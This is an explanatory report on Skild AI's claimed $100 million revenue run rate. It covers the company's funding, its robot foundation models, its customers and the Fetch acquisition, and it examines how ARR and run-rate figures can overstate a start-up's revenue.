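# Skild AI's $100 Million Revenue Run Rate and Its Robot Foundation Model

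## What did Skild AI announce, and what does it sell?

Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company, makes software that controls robots. On 10 September 2026 it announced that it had passed $100 million in annual revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to its announcement, *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, Skild reached that rate ten months after its first commercial deployment and had more than 60 paying customers by then. They use the software to move goods, make deliveries, inspect sites, provide security and prepare food, among other jobs. The technology news site TNW, citing a Bloomberg story, reported in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* that the software runs on hundreds of robots and that only eight companies were using it earlier in the year. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which invests in Skild and supplies the computing platform it trains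 on, referred to the 60 more loosely as "deployment partnerships".

Sixteen days earlier, on 25 August, Skild had released S1, a model that attempts a new task after receiving one video of a person doing it. S1 was not on the market for nearly all of the ten months in which the revenue built up, and customers paid mostly for earlier software.

### The company and its funding

Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, both professors at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, founded Skild in 2023. Pathak is chief executive and Gupta is president. Gupta had spent the previous four years building a robotics laboratory inside Meta's AI research division, as he told an interviewer in TNW's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026).

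Skild is best known for selling software that runs on other companies' robots and making none of its own. In March 2026, Skild AI (2026) announced that two large makers of robot arms, ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, would build the software into their products. Skild has since bought a robotics business from Zebra Technologies, so that description no longer covers everything it does. Gupta's reason for staying out of hardware is that, he argues, no single task or type of machine produces enough data to train a neural network that controls robots. A company that sells software for every kind of robot can, in principle, train on data from all of them.

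Investors have put money into this idea at a quickly rising price.

| Date | Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Series A | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank, Jeff Bezos |
| June 2025 | Series B | $135 million in reported commitments, part of a larger round | about $4.5 billion | SoftBank |
| January 2026 | Series C | about $1.4 billion | more than $14 billion | SoftBank |

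The 2024 figures come from Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised Skild on the round, and the 2026 figures come from a Skild AI press release. The middle row is less certain because Bloomberg's *Nvidia, Samsung Plan Investments in Robotics Startup Skild AI* (2025) relied on unnamed people for the amounts from the two smaller backers at that valuation, $25 million from Nvidia and $10 million from Samsung. Digital Watch's *Nvidia and Samsung invest in Skild AI, boosting robotics innovation* put SoftBank's share at $100 million. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) noted that the January 2026 valuation was more than triple that of seven months earlier.

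Accounts differ on how much Skild has raised in total. Crow (2026), in *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*, gives over $2 billion. *Skild AI Raises $1.4 Billion as Investors Chase General-Purpose Robotics*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites the data company Crunchbase's count of more than $1.8 billion. Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, gives nearly $1.7 billion, which matches the sum of the 2024 and 2026 rounds, with nothing for 2025. If the $2 billion figure is right, the Series B and any smaller rounds brought in roughly $300 million or more.

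### How factories program robots

Most factory robots replay a list of positions. An operator uses a teach pendant, a handheld control unit wired to the robot, to drive the arm to each position the job requires in turn and record it. The robot then runs through the recorded positions for every part that comes down the line. *5 Ways to Program a Robot*, by the robot maker Yaskawa, estimates that companies use this method to program nearly 90% of the industrial robots now in production.

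Pendant programming works well for one part made in huge numbers, since a car plant can program a weld once and repeat it a million times. But a part with a new shape needs new points. *Traditional robot programming vs AI & machine vision*, a post on the site of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports that three weld seams on a single part took an hour and 35 minutes to program by pendant. The robot's work area produces nothing during that time. Programmers can avoid the stoppage by writing the program in a virtual copy of the work area, but real parts and clamps never quite match the copy, so someone still has to test the result on the real robot with a pendant. The post is by the marketing chief of Abagy, which sells an AI alternative and reports doing the same three seams in ten minutes, so the comparison comes from a vendor. The post's account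 of how pendants work agrees with that of Yaskawa, which sells them.

Switching to a different robot also takes work, because each manufacturer has its own programming language and a person who can program one brand may not know how to program another. Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the IFR, writes in its *Advances in programming lower cost of adoption* that moving an application to another maker's robot has traditionally taken significant reprogramming. The Abagy post credits her with an estimate that programming and integration (fitting the robot into the rest of the line) make up 50 to 70% of the cost of a robot application. *Robot programming methods*, from the British trade association Automate UK, gives the same range but says it held "until recently".

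That qualification matters because Skild also competes with alternatives to pendant programming. On many of the lighter arms that work beside people, an operator can guide the arm through the motion by hand. Other tools let engineers assemble a program from ready-made blocks, and Bieller cites expert estimates that these save up to 75% of installation time and cost. Both make it cheaper to write a fixed program, but somebody still has to revise the program if a supplier alters a component or the factory moves a workbench. Skild describes this kind of change as the one constant of its deployments.

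### What a robot foundation model is meant to change

A robot foundation model is one large neural network, trained on varied data and intended for many kinds of robots and tasks. It supplies a policy, the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into movements, instead of a list of recorded positions. In a robot loading a dishwasher, for example, the policy repeatedly takes in camera images and the current angles of the arm's joints, then outputs the next small movement. If a plate lies a few centimetres to the left of where the last one lay, the images differ and the policy outputs a different movement, without anyone having to record a new position.

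Skild AI's *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) describes a version of the company's software that used two layered policies. The slower policy chose an action, such as where to move or what to grasp. The faster one converted that choice into joint angles and motor torques, the turning forces that move the robot's body.

The conversion depends on the robot's embodiment, meaning its physical form. A four-legged robot, a humanoid and an arm bolted to a table have different embodiments, so the motor commands that move one towards a box would be useless to the other two. Developers have usually trained a policy for a single embodiment. Skild trains across many and treats the human body as another, which lets it use videos of people as training data.

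No stock of robot data compares to the text on the internet, so in 2025 Skild divided training into two stages. Pre-training, the broad first stage, used videos of people handling objects and very large numbers of simulated trials. For instance, a network might process clips of people cooking, then try to grip a simulated pan thousands of times, with the weight and friction changed each time. Gupta explains the need for simulation by comparing it to tennis practice. He says nobody becomes Roger Federer by watching him, and that simulation supplies the practice, including practice in high wind with a wet ball.

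Next came post-training, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to suit a particular job. It used data from real robots, much of it from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while the system records camera footage and joint movements. To prepare a two-armed robot for an assembly job, for example, an operator steers both arms through fitting and fastening a part many times. Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026) calls this the richest form of data, but it is slow to collect because each hour of recording requires a person and a robot for an hour.

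A few figures indicate how much post-training the jobs required. According to NVIDIA's customer profile, *Skild AI*, the software reaches 60 to 80% task performance within hours of data collection. Gupta told Crow that at NVIDIA's Houston factory, Skild's earlier model took three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy. These are different measurements and probably different tasks, but they fit a pattern Skild describes elsewhere, in which the last few per cent take far more effort than everything before them. In *Introducing S1*, its August 2026 account of the new model, Skild says a robust policy for a moderately complex task requires tens to hundreds of hours of data, recorded in the conditions where the robot will work.

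The foundation model had changed the work required for a new task from writing a program to collecting data, but had not eliminated it. Skild acknowledges this in the same post. It cites research co-authored by Pathak in which policies with no pre-training matched the best performance of a post-trained foundation model once there was enough task-specific data, and it asks what the point of pre-training is. Its answer is that pre-training should let a robot pick up a new task without post-training.

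Other companies have built vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The best-known family comes from Physical Intelligence, a competitor of Skild, whose first such model, π0, appeared in October 2024; a later version folded clothes with a pair of industrial arms, though it had been shown no demonstrations of folding on those arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). In 2025 Skild dismissed much of this field, complaining that competitors took a model trained on pictures and text, added less than 1% of real robot data, and got a system that could name objects but had little ability to handle them. Its later objection is narrower and easier to accept. A sentence works well for asking someone to hand over a mug, but it is a poor way to teach anyone to fold a fitted sheet, which people teach by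 demonstration.

### The Skild Brain and S1

Skild Brain is the company's name for all versions of its robot control software. Skild first showed it to the public in July 2025, when a press release said customers were buying a general model post-trained with real-world data for each customer's job. Skild Brain earned about $30 million in 2025, and ABB and Universal Robots agreed to build it into their machines.

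S1 is one model in that line. It takes a video of a task as its prompt and attempts the task without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In its headline on the September announcement, TNW credited the $100 million to "a brain that learns from one video", but S1 is too new to have generated much of that revenue.

Skild's statements about how far S1 had progressed by then are not entirely consistent. The August post describes it as "already at work with our commercial partners", and Pathak told Wessling that it was helping in production and helping to win customers. The September announcement is more cautious in its specifics, saying that Skild is "working towards deploying S1" at one manufacturer and piloting it in commercial kitchens with another partner. Eight days later, Gupta told Crow that the company had tested S1 with customers, with the NVIDIA factory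 as the best example, and that it should be ready to install in 2027. Most likely, S1 was running in trials at a few customers' sites while most of the paid work ran on earlier versions. The announcement does not give S1's share of revenue, so some of the $100 million may come from those trials.

Skild also makes different claims under the two names. Its claims that the software can run any robot, and can keep a machine moving after it loses a limb or jams a wheel, refer to results from before S1. Its January 2026 press release already described those results as in-context learning, but the context then was the robot's own recent experience of moving, not a video. Pathak told Wessling that the humanoid results came from an earlier version of the model, and that Skild had not yet had time to scale S1 to humanoids.

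## What does $100 million in run-rate revenue measure?

Skild's $100 million is a projection of annual revenue from its latest sales. The company has not said that it earned that much in the past year, and it probably did not, since its first commercial deployment came only ten months earlier. How much the projection differs from the past year's revenue depends on which recent period Skild annualized and which payments it counted, and it has published neither.

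### Four measures of revenue

Private companies tend to describe their sales with an annualised figure. Three such figures are common, and each can differ widely from recognised revenue, the amount that appears in a company's accounts.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | Revenue in the latest period × the number of such periods in a year (one month × 12, or one week × 52) |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR) | The latest month's subscription revenue × 12 |
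| Contracted ARR | ARR + the yearly value of subscriptions that customers have signed for but that have not started |
| Recognised revenue | The sum of the prices of all goods delivered and services performed during the period |

Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, writes that a run rate is typically the latest month's revenue times twelve. The Information, a technology news site, defines ARR the same way but counts only subscription revenue. Palazzolo's *The New Fake Math of AI Startup ARR* describes contracted ARR as revenue that could come from signed contracts once the start-up delivers the product. Recognised revenue is stricter, because a signed contract alone does not count. In *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty 'ARR'* (Garfinkle, 2025), Bradley Bennett, an accounting professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, says that a company books revenue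 when it provides the service or delivers the goods.

The four measures can give very different figures for the same contract. Suppose a robotics company signs a customer in March. The customer agrees to buy $600,000 of equipment, to be delivered in June, and to pay $100,000 a month for software for a year, also starting in June. In March the contract adds $1.2 million to contracted ARR and nothing to the other measures. In June the company's revenue from this customer is $700,000, which gives a run rate of $8.4 million, while ARR is $1.2 million. In July the run rate drops to $1.2 million because the equipment sale does not recur. By the end of December the company has recognised $1.3 million in revenue, for the equipment and seven months of software.

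Run-rate revenue is not part of GAAP, the accounting rules that American companies follow, so it has no standard definition. According to Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes use recent bookings (newly signed orders) instead.

### Skild's two labels for one number

Skild AI uses two of these terms for the same $100 million. Its September announcement uses "ARR" in the subtitle and "annual revenue run rate" in the first sentence, and defines neither. NVIDIA repeated the second term. According to TNW, Bloomberg called the figure "recurring revenue run-rate", which combines the two.

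For a company that sells only subscriptions, run-rate revenue and annual recurring revenue (ARR) are almost the same, and people use the terms interchangeably. The two can differ more in robotics, because someone has to supply the machine, install it and fit it into the production line. Customers may pay for that work only once, and a run rate can include those payments even though ARR should exclude them.

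A run rate of $100 million a year is $8.33 million a month. If $3 million of Skild's latest month had come from one-off equipment or set-up fees, the remaining $5.33 million would be about $64 million a year in recurring revenue. The company could still truthfully announce a $100 million run rate, but it would be wrong to call that figure "ARR", because more than a third of it would not be recurring. Palazzolo's *AI Startups Continue to Masquerade as SaaS Businesses* mentions AI start-ups that included non-recurring consulting fees in ARR, but nobody has reported that Skild did so.

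The figure could also include contracts that have not started. That would matter more in robotics than in most software because robots are installed one at a time, which Gupta calls "a very slow process". Skild's phrase "60+ paying customers" is some evidence against this, since it suggests that the customers behind the figure had at least begun to pay. However, a customer paying for a trial at one site may have signed for ten more sites.

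Even if every dollar recurs, a run rate that has just reached $100 million is a poor guide to how much money has come in so far. If the run rate climbs evenly from zero to $100 million over ten months, it averages $50 million a year, and the company brings in about $42 million over that period. Sales seldom grow that evenly, and the total depends on the shape of the curve. A company that started at a $10 million run rate and grew about 26% every month would also reach $100 million in ten months, but would have brought in about $33 million.

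### The $30 million of 2025

Skild AI's growth rate depends on its earlier revenue figure, which is no better defined than the $100 million run rate. In its January 2026 press release, the company said it "grew from zero to about $30M revenue in just a few months in 2025". In a post published the same day, it used the term "live revenue" instead. It defined neither term. Skild AI may have used "live" to mean income from working robots, as opposed to the value of signed contracts.

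Later reports described the figure as money earned. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that the company had "recorded" roughly $30 million within a few months. TNW's article based on its August interview with Gupta gave the figure as roughly $30 million "in under six months in 2025".

If that version is right, $30 million in under six months is already a rate of more than $60 million a year, and going from there to $100 million by September 2026 is growth of less than two-thirds. Comparing the $30 million directly with the $100 million overstates the growth, making revenue appear to more than triple, because it sets part of a year's sales against an annualised rate.

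The figures are harder to reconcile if sales were rising during those months, as one would expect of a company starting from zero. If revenue rose steadily from zero and totaled $30 million over six months, the run rate at the end would have been $120 million. Skild would then have passed $100 million before the end of 2025, but it announced reaching that level in September 2026.

The dates do not fit either. Ten months before the announcement is about 10 November 2025, some seven weeks before the end of that year. Earning $30 million in seven weeks would mean a rate above $200 million a year, more than twice what the company announced the following September. Even if Skild rounded "ten months" down from nearly eleven, the rate would still be about $130 million a year.

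There is also evidence that the company had customers well before November. Sriram (2025) interviewed both founders for a Reuters report that July, *Amazon-backed Skild AI unveils general-purpose AI model for multi-purpose robots*. The report named LG CNS, the IT services arm of the Korean group LG, as a client, alongside unnamed partners in logistics and other industries. It also described robots that customers had deployed sending data back to Skild.

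Skild has not reconciled these statements in any of its announcements. The simplest guess is that the $30 million was itself a run rate, reached at the end of 2025. People normally use phrases like "grew from zero to about $30M" to describe a rate. If so, December sales were about $2.5 million, and the run rate more than tripled in eight or nine months. But TNW reported that Gupta gave $30 million as revenue in 2025. Alternatively, "first commercial deployment" may mean something narrow, such as the first installation to go beyond a trial, and much of the 2025 revenue may have come from earlier pilots or development work. In that case, the company was earning money for longer than ten months, and some of the early revenue was probably not recurring.

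Skild's growth rate also reflects an acquisition. The company bought Zebra's robotics automation business in April 2026, and a run rate includes a purchased company's sales from the day the deal closes. The effect looks small, because the Fetch robots that came with the business bring in only 4% of revenue.

### The dispute over ARR at AI start-ups

Skild is one of many young AI companies whose headline revenue figure is hard to interpret. ARR comes from subscription software, for which business customers typically paid a yearly fee per user. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* ("Is ARR really the golden metric for AI model companies?", 2026), lists three conditions that made ARR useful for valuing subscription software companies: customers kept renewing, they found it expensive to switch suppliers, and one more customer cost almost nothing to serve. Investors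 could also estimate fairly well how much signed business would turn into paying business, and Garfinkle puts the usual share at 80 to 90%.

AI start-ups often sell to customers who are still experimenting. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were counting pilots, one-time deals or contracts not yet activated as recurring revenue. The founder of a defence start-up claimed $325,000 of ARR. When the investor asked about the deal, it turned out to be a two-week pilot, and the founder had it "on good authority" that the customer would keep paying the same amount. Another investor described million-dollar annual contracts that the customer could cancel after three months without giving a reason.

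Start-ups now pitch themselves partly on how fast their revenue grows. Garfinkle's examples include Cursor, a coding tool that went from nothing to $100 million of ARR in a year, and Cluely, an AI assistant whose makers said they had doubled ARR to $7 million in a week. One investor complained that founders feel they have to match start-ups that reached $100 million in a record number of days. Skild makes the same kind of claim when it announces $100 million in ten months. Competing on speed gives a company a reason to choose the most generous definition of revenue available, though that doesn't make Skild's number false.

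By 2026 the argument had moved to contracted revenue. Scott Stevenson of Spellbook, which makes AI software for lawyers, accused other start-ups of inflating their ARR. For *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026), TechCrunch asked more than a dozen founders, investors and finance professionals about the accusation. They confirmed that the practice was common and that investors often knew about it. The main method was to report contracted ARR without the word "contracted". *The Letter VCs Are Quietly Deleting from ARR*, a post on the developer site DEV, cites one investor's estimate, given to TechCrunch, that contracted ARR and ARR can differ by as much as 70%. The post also defends contracted ARR where a company labels it properly and installation takes months or years after signing. That defense would seem to apply to robotics.

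A company can also raise its run rate by annualising revenue from a shorter period, without changing what it counts as revenue. Huxiu gives two Chinese examples. MiniMax, a developer of AI models, told investors in August 2026 that its ARR had passed $800 million, and management later acknowledged that this was one week's revenue times 52. The company had recognised $116.6 million in the first half of the year, or about $19.4 million a month, while $800 million a year implies more than $66 million a month. Its competitor Zhipu published both monthly and weekly calculations. August revenue times 12 gave about $1.6 billion, and revenue from the last week of August times 52 gave over $2 billion, a difference of at least 25%, which would be enough to turn an $80 million run rate into $100 million.

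Run rates have a reasonable defence, and the best example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Willison quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that Anthropic takes its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13, and adds 12 times its monthly subscriptions. In early April 2026 Anthropic said this figure had passed $30 billion. Augment Pulse, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts its actual first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, or $19.2 billion annualised. A $30 billion run rate implies $7.5 billion a quarter, and Anthropic went on to project $10.9 billion for the second quarter. Because the company was growing so fast, past revenue badly understated its size, and even the run rate turned out to be low.

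The defence works only if the sales continue. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO* warns that a run rate can overstate growth if it is based on a seasonally strong period. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst says Anthropic's revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual", since customers who pay by use can stop at any time. Carta's *How Founders Should Talk About Revenue and Commitments* classes usage fees as non-recurring revenue for the same reason. If Skild charges some customers by the task or the delivery, those fees could count towards its run rate but not, on Carta's definition, towards its ARR.

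Skild's revenue may be more likely to recur than that of many software start-ups. *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent*, guidance from Intel's venture arm, Intel Capital, suggests that spending on AI is more likely to become recurring when the product directly affects the customer's own revenue, and that internal productivity projects with vague returns often stall. A robot that assembles goods for sale contributes directly to the customer's revenue, and a factory that has rebuilt a production line around it has some reason to keep paying.

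The dispute continued after Skild's announcement. In October, Wheatley (2026) wrote in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that AI shares had fallen after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was well below what investors had believed. Later that month, Chang (2026) wrote in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* that founders and investors were asking whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that have not yet produced sales.

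### What Skild would have to disclose

Skild is a private company, so it does not have to file quarterly accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Garfinkle points out that venture investors do not necessarily audit the companies they back. Still, a few facts would resolve most of the uncertainty.

Skild could first disclose how it calculated the figure, including whether it scaled up revenue from a week, a month or a quarter, and whether it counted only robots already at work. It could also disclose the share that came from one-off payments, including equipment, installation and paid trials. Anyone could then repeat the $64 million calculation above with real numbers.

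Contract length matters because calling revenue "recurring" implies that customers will keep paying. At the same monthly price, a three-year contract, a monthly arrangement, and a one-year contract that the customer can leave after three months all add the same amount to a run rate. To show how likely its revenue is to recur, Skild would need to publish its contract lengths and cancellation terms.

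Renewals would be even better evidence, but Skild can't have had many by September. If the first commercial deployment was in November 2025, a one-year contract signed then would not come up for renewal until two months after the announcement. Most of the 60 customers joined later than that, since TNW put the number at eight earlier in 2026. Skild could instead report how many trials have become longer contracts and whether its earliest customers have added or removed robots.

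The last item is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. For Skild, those costs might include hardware, computing and the engineers who install and repair the robots. Huxiu puts the gross margins of AI model companies at only 20 to 30%. A full year at Skild's run rate would leave $25 million for research and other expenses at a 25% margin, or $75 million at a 75% margin.

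## Who pays Skild, and for what?

In its September announcement, Skild AI attributed 10% of its revenue to "mobility" and 4% to the Fetch products it acquired from Zebra. At a $100 million run rate, those shares are worth $10 million and $4 million a year. The company did not itemise the other $86 million. It also did not define mobility, which presumably covers robots that mainly travel, such as four-legged machines that patrol a site. Fetch robots travel too, so the 4% may be part of the 10%, which would leave $90 million unexplained.

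The mobility share is small for a company whose listed jobs include delivery, inspection and security, which all mostly involve moving around. If mobility brings in only a tenth of revenue, most of the rest probably comes from manipulation, meaning robots that pick up, pack or assemble things. But the manipulation projects Skild has described publicly are recent, and some are still trials. Pathak has mentioned cafes in Japan and warehouses in the United States as customers, but the company declined to name them, TNW reported. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the revenue with customers.

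### Named customers and partners

Skild and its partners have named about ten organisations, and their projects are at very different stages.

| Organisation | Work | Status by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and Foxconn | Assembling AI servers in Houston | Commercial deployment under way; payment terms undisclosed |
| Sumitomo Wiring Systems | Making wire harnesses for vehicles | Plan |
| Mitsui & Co. | Commercial kitchens | Pilot |
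| ABM, at LaGuardia Airport | Monitoring air quality | Pilot |
| Pittsburgh International Airport | Undisclosed | In use, according to Gupta; terms undisclosed |
| LG CNS | Industrial humanoids | Partnership, with trials |
| ABB Robotics, Universal Robots, Mobile Industrial Robots | Building the Skild Brain into their robots | Integration agreed; no sales disclosed |

The most advanced project is in Houston, where Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, builds racks of NVIDIA's Blackwell servers. *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* (Sriram, 2026) reported in March that the companies called the project an early commercial deployment, but Skild AI's press release from the same day said only that the company was "planning to ship" the software. According to TNW, the robots were working on the lines by August. In Skild AI's *The Reindustrial Revolution* (2026),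 a pair of robot arms places a busbar (a metal bar that carries current), adds a part called a limit block, drives 16 screws and then removes the limit block.

Neither Skild nor its partners have disclosed how many robots do this, or whether NVIDIA or Foxconn pays for them. In a separate project, Foxconn planned to put fewer than ten wheeled humanoids on a server line at the site in April, according to *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026). The article did not link those robots to Skild, but if Foxconn is introducing Skild's software at a similar pace, Houston accounts for only a small part of the $86 million.

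Sumitomo Wiring Systems makes wire harnesses, the bundles of cable and connectors that carry power and signals through a car. Cables bend and tangle, so people still do much of the assembly. The wider group has responded by redesigning the harness. Sumitomo Electric's *Improving the automation rate to about 50 percent* promotes a new type that machines can make about half of. Skild hopes that S1 will eventually do steps that manufacturers had considered impossible to automate.

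Skild says the supply chains of Mitsui, a Japanese trading house, serve 1.4 million meals a day. That is the market Skild could reach through Mitsui, not the size of the kitchen pilot.

At LaGuardia, Skild's customer is ABM, a contractor that maintains Terminal B for its operator. ABM (2026) announced a pilot there in July that uses a Skild inspection robot and cleaning robots from another supplier. The Skild robot is a wheeled "dog" that measures pollutants, temperature and humidity at the height where passengers breathe, and reports overflowing bins. AviationPros' *Meet the new robot dog patrolling LaGuardia Airport*, a republished Fast Company article, reports that ABM would not disclose what the robots cost. After the pilot, ABM will decide whether to keep the robots, buy more or try them at other airports.

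Coverage of the LaGuardia robot also shows how loosely people use the word "deployed" in robotics. In January 2026, six months before ABM announced its pilot, Arise News' *Robotics Startup Skild AI Surges Past $14 Billion Valuation* reported that a client had already deployed a Skild-powered robot at the airport to monitor air quality. TNW's August article mentioned a "LaGuardia trial" in one paragraph and said the software was "deployed at LaGuardia Airport" in another. A company that pays for a trial is a paying customer, so some of the 60 may be running pilots, as ABM is.

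Even less is public about Skild's work in Pittsburgh. Gupta told a conference in September that the company's software had reached the city's airport and cafes in Tokyo, Crow reported. The report doesn't include the terms of either arrangement.

LG CNS, the Korean client that Reuters named in 2025, became a partner and an investor at the same time, according to The Korea Times' *LG CNS partners with Skild AI to develop humanoid solution* (2025). A year later, LG CNS was running several proof-of-concept projects with robots trained on data from warehouses and factories, according to Digital Today. Such projects test whether a technology works at all, and some of these may use Skild's software. LG CNS may also intend to resell the technology to its own clients, in which case larger payments would come only after the trials succeed.

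The three robot makers are sales channels more than customers. ABB Robotics and Universal Robots make robot arms. Mobile Industrial Robots, which has the same owner as Universal Robots, makes vehicles that carry goods around factories. Pathak told Sriram that makers with hundreds of thousands of robots already in use offer "a path to extreme scalability". In March, Skild said it aimed to build its software into the three makers' products. It has not disclosed whether the makers pay a fee in advance, pay for each robot sold, or leave Skild to charge the factory.

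### The purchase of Fetch Robotics

Skild got part of its customer base and all of its own hardware line by buying a business that Zebra Technologies, an Illinois company known for barcode scanners and label printers, no longer wanted. The business began as Fetch Robotics, which Melonee Wise founded in 2014 to make autonomous mobile robots (AMRs), wheeled machines that carry goods around a warehouse and find their own way. Zebra already owned 5% of Fetch when it agreed to buy the rest for $290 million (Zebra Technologies, 2021). That price valued the whole company at about $305 million, roughly 30 times its annualised sales of about $10 million at the time.

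In December 2025 Zebra announced that it was leaving the robotics business. It expected to save at least $20 million a year after one-time charges of up to $80 million, including about $60 million for writing down assets, according to a regulatory filing quoted in *Skild AI acquires Zebra Technologies’ robotics business segment* (Culverhouse, 2026). If the unit's sales were anywhere near the $4 million a year that Fetch products now bring Skild, it was losing a lot of money. Zebra gave a different reason for leaving in its *Zebra 2025 Annual Report to Stockholders*. It wanted to prioritize other kinds of automation, including machine vision and RFID, the radio tags that let a scanner identify goods without seeing them.

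Skild announced the purchase on 15 April 2026. Zebra received cash and an equity stake in Skild, according to Evertiq's *Skild AI acquires Zebra’s robotics automation business* (2026), but neither company disclosed the amounts. Given the write-down and the planned closure, the price was probably far below what Zebra had paid.

Pathak told Oitzman (2026), in *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra*, that "the Fetch Team is the main reason for the acquisition", because its members had years of experience in putting robots to work. However, Automated Warehouse's *Zebra Technologies winds down mobile robot group acquired with Fetch* had reported, from unnamed sources, that Zebra would lay off most of its robotics staff by the end of 2025 and keep about a quarter until March 2026 to manage existing deployments. Skild announced its purchase two weeks after March ended. Oitzman noted that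 the number of employees remaining had not been disclosed and thought that many of the best had probably left.

The other attraction was Symmetry, Zebra's software for managing robot fleets. A robot's policy controls the movements of one machine, while Symmetry assigns jobs across the fleet. It also directs warehouse workers, using live data from devices they wear. For an online order, it might send a mobile robot to the right aisle, have the nearest worker load the item, and then send the robot to the packing area. Pathak told Bloomberg that adding this software would let Skild control large groups of robots at once and even run an entire warehouse (*Skild AI Acquires Zebra Technologies’ Robotics Automation Unit*, 2026).

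In its press release on the deal, Skild AI described a warehouse where humanoids would pick items, arms would pack them, mobile robots would carry them and robot dogs would inspect the building, with Symmetry coordinating them all. Skild also expected such warehouses to supply training data. For the time being, it planned to support the Fetch robots already in use and sell new ones, though Oitzman found it unclear whether Skild would keep developing the Fetch robot.

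The financial contribution so far is modest. Sales of Fetch products are running at less than half their annualised 2021 level. That may be partly because customers had little reason to order robots from a division that was closing. Skild has not defined "Fetch solutions", so the figure may leave out Symmetry.

### From eight customers to more than 60

Buying Fetch may have added more to Skild's customer count than to its revenue. Skild was working with "more than eight" customers in January 2026, according to Arise News, and claimed more than 60 in September, having bought Fetch between those dates. Zebra had kept staff on to look after existing deployments, and Skild promised to support them, so some customers must have come with the business.

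Skild has not disclosed whether the 60 customers include the Fetch customers it inherited. It counts Fetch revenue in the $100 million, so it would be odd to leave out the companies that pay it. But Skild wrote that it had "scaled to" 60 customers in ten months, which most readers would take to mean customers it had won. TNW reported that Skild's software runs on robots at more than 60 companies, which would not describe a warehouse whose Fetch robots still use their original software. The total most likely includes at least some inherited customers, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

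Skild's sales record depends heavily on how many of its 60 customers came from Fetch. If none did, Skild signed up about 52 new customers in roughly eight months. If 30 did, it signed up about 22. In that case, the Fetch customers would pay an average of about $133,000 a year each, and the other 30 an average of about $3.2 million.

### Revenue per customer and per robot

A $100 million run rate across all 60 customers averages about $1.7 million a year per customer. The average per robot is less certain because Skild has said only that "hundreds" are in operation. If that means 300 to 900 robots, customers have 5 to 15 each on average, and each robot brings in an average of about $110,000 to $330,000 a year.

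Those are large sums for software alone. A robot that works two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, works 4,000 hours, so the range works out to $28 to $83 an hour. The lower figure is close to what an American factory worker earns. The higher would be hard to justify for work a person can do just as quickly, especially if the customer also had to buy the robot.

Customers are probably also paying for other things, most obviously the robots themselves. The World Economic Forum's profile *Skild AI* says the company provides "full-stack" robots, meaning both the machine and the software, for visual inspection, data collection and patrols. Contrary Research's profile *Skild AI* says the company was already starting out by providing robots for industrial settings as of November 2024, before it had any reported customers. Since April 2026 it has also had Fetch robots to sell.

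Customers may also pay Skild to install and repair the robots, collect training data at their site, or develop software for a job no robot has done before. *Skild AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports that Skild is developing private cloud services through which customers could train and run models, which would add to its income from licences.

Skild publishes no price list, and none of its contracts are public. NVIDIA writes, however, that experience from commercial deployments can feed into Skild's general model "where customer agreements permit". Some contracts evidently let Skild learn from the customer's robots, and others may not. Skild has a reason to offer lower prices to customers that allow it.

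A few very large contracts can also raise the average well above what most customers pay. If one customer paid $40 million a year, the other 59 would average about $1 million, and losing that customer would cut the run rate by 40%. Skild has not disclosed what share of its revenue comes from its biggest customers. The limited public evidence on individual sites doesn't suggest that a typical customer pays the $1.7 million average. ABM's announcement mentions a single Skild robot at LaGuardia, and a one-robot pilot is unlikely to cost that much.

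### Investors who are also customers

Several companies have more than one relationship with Skild, and NVIDIA has the most. It is an investor and a supplier, develops simulation software with Skild, and benefits from the work in Houston, where Skild's robots help build NVIDIA's products.

SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business for $5.38 billion. Sriram reported that the companies expected to complete the sale in mid-to-late 2026. Once they do, SoftBank, Skild's lead investor, will own one of the robot makers that have agreed to build in Skild's software.

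LG CNS invested about 10 billion won ($7.29 million) through the LG group's venture capital arm, according to *LG CNS Taps U.S. Robotics Firm to Develop Industrial AI Humanoids* (Choi, 2025), and LG also took part in the 2026 round. Zebra is a shareholder because of the Fetch sale, and Symmetry still relies on data from Zebra's wearable devices. Samsung has also invested, but neither company has announced that Samsung uses Skild's software. When Skild AI listed its strategic investors in January, it also named the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric and the American hospital operator CommonSpirit. Both could plausibly become customers.

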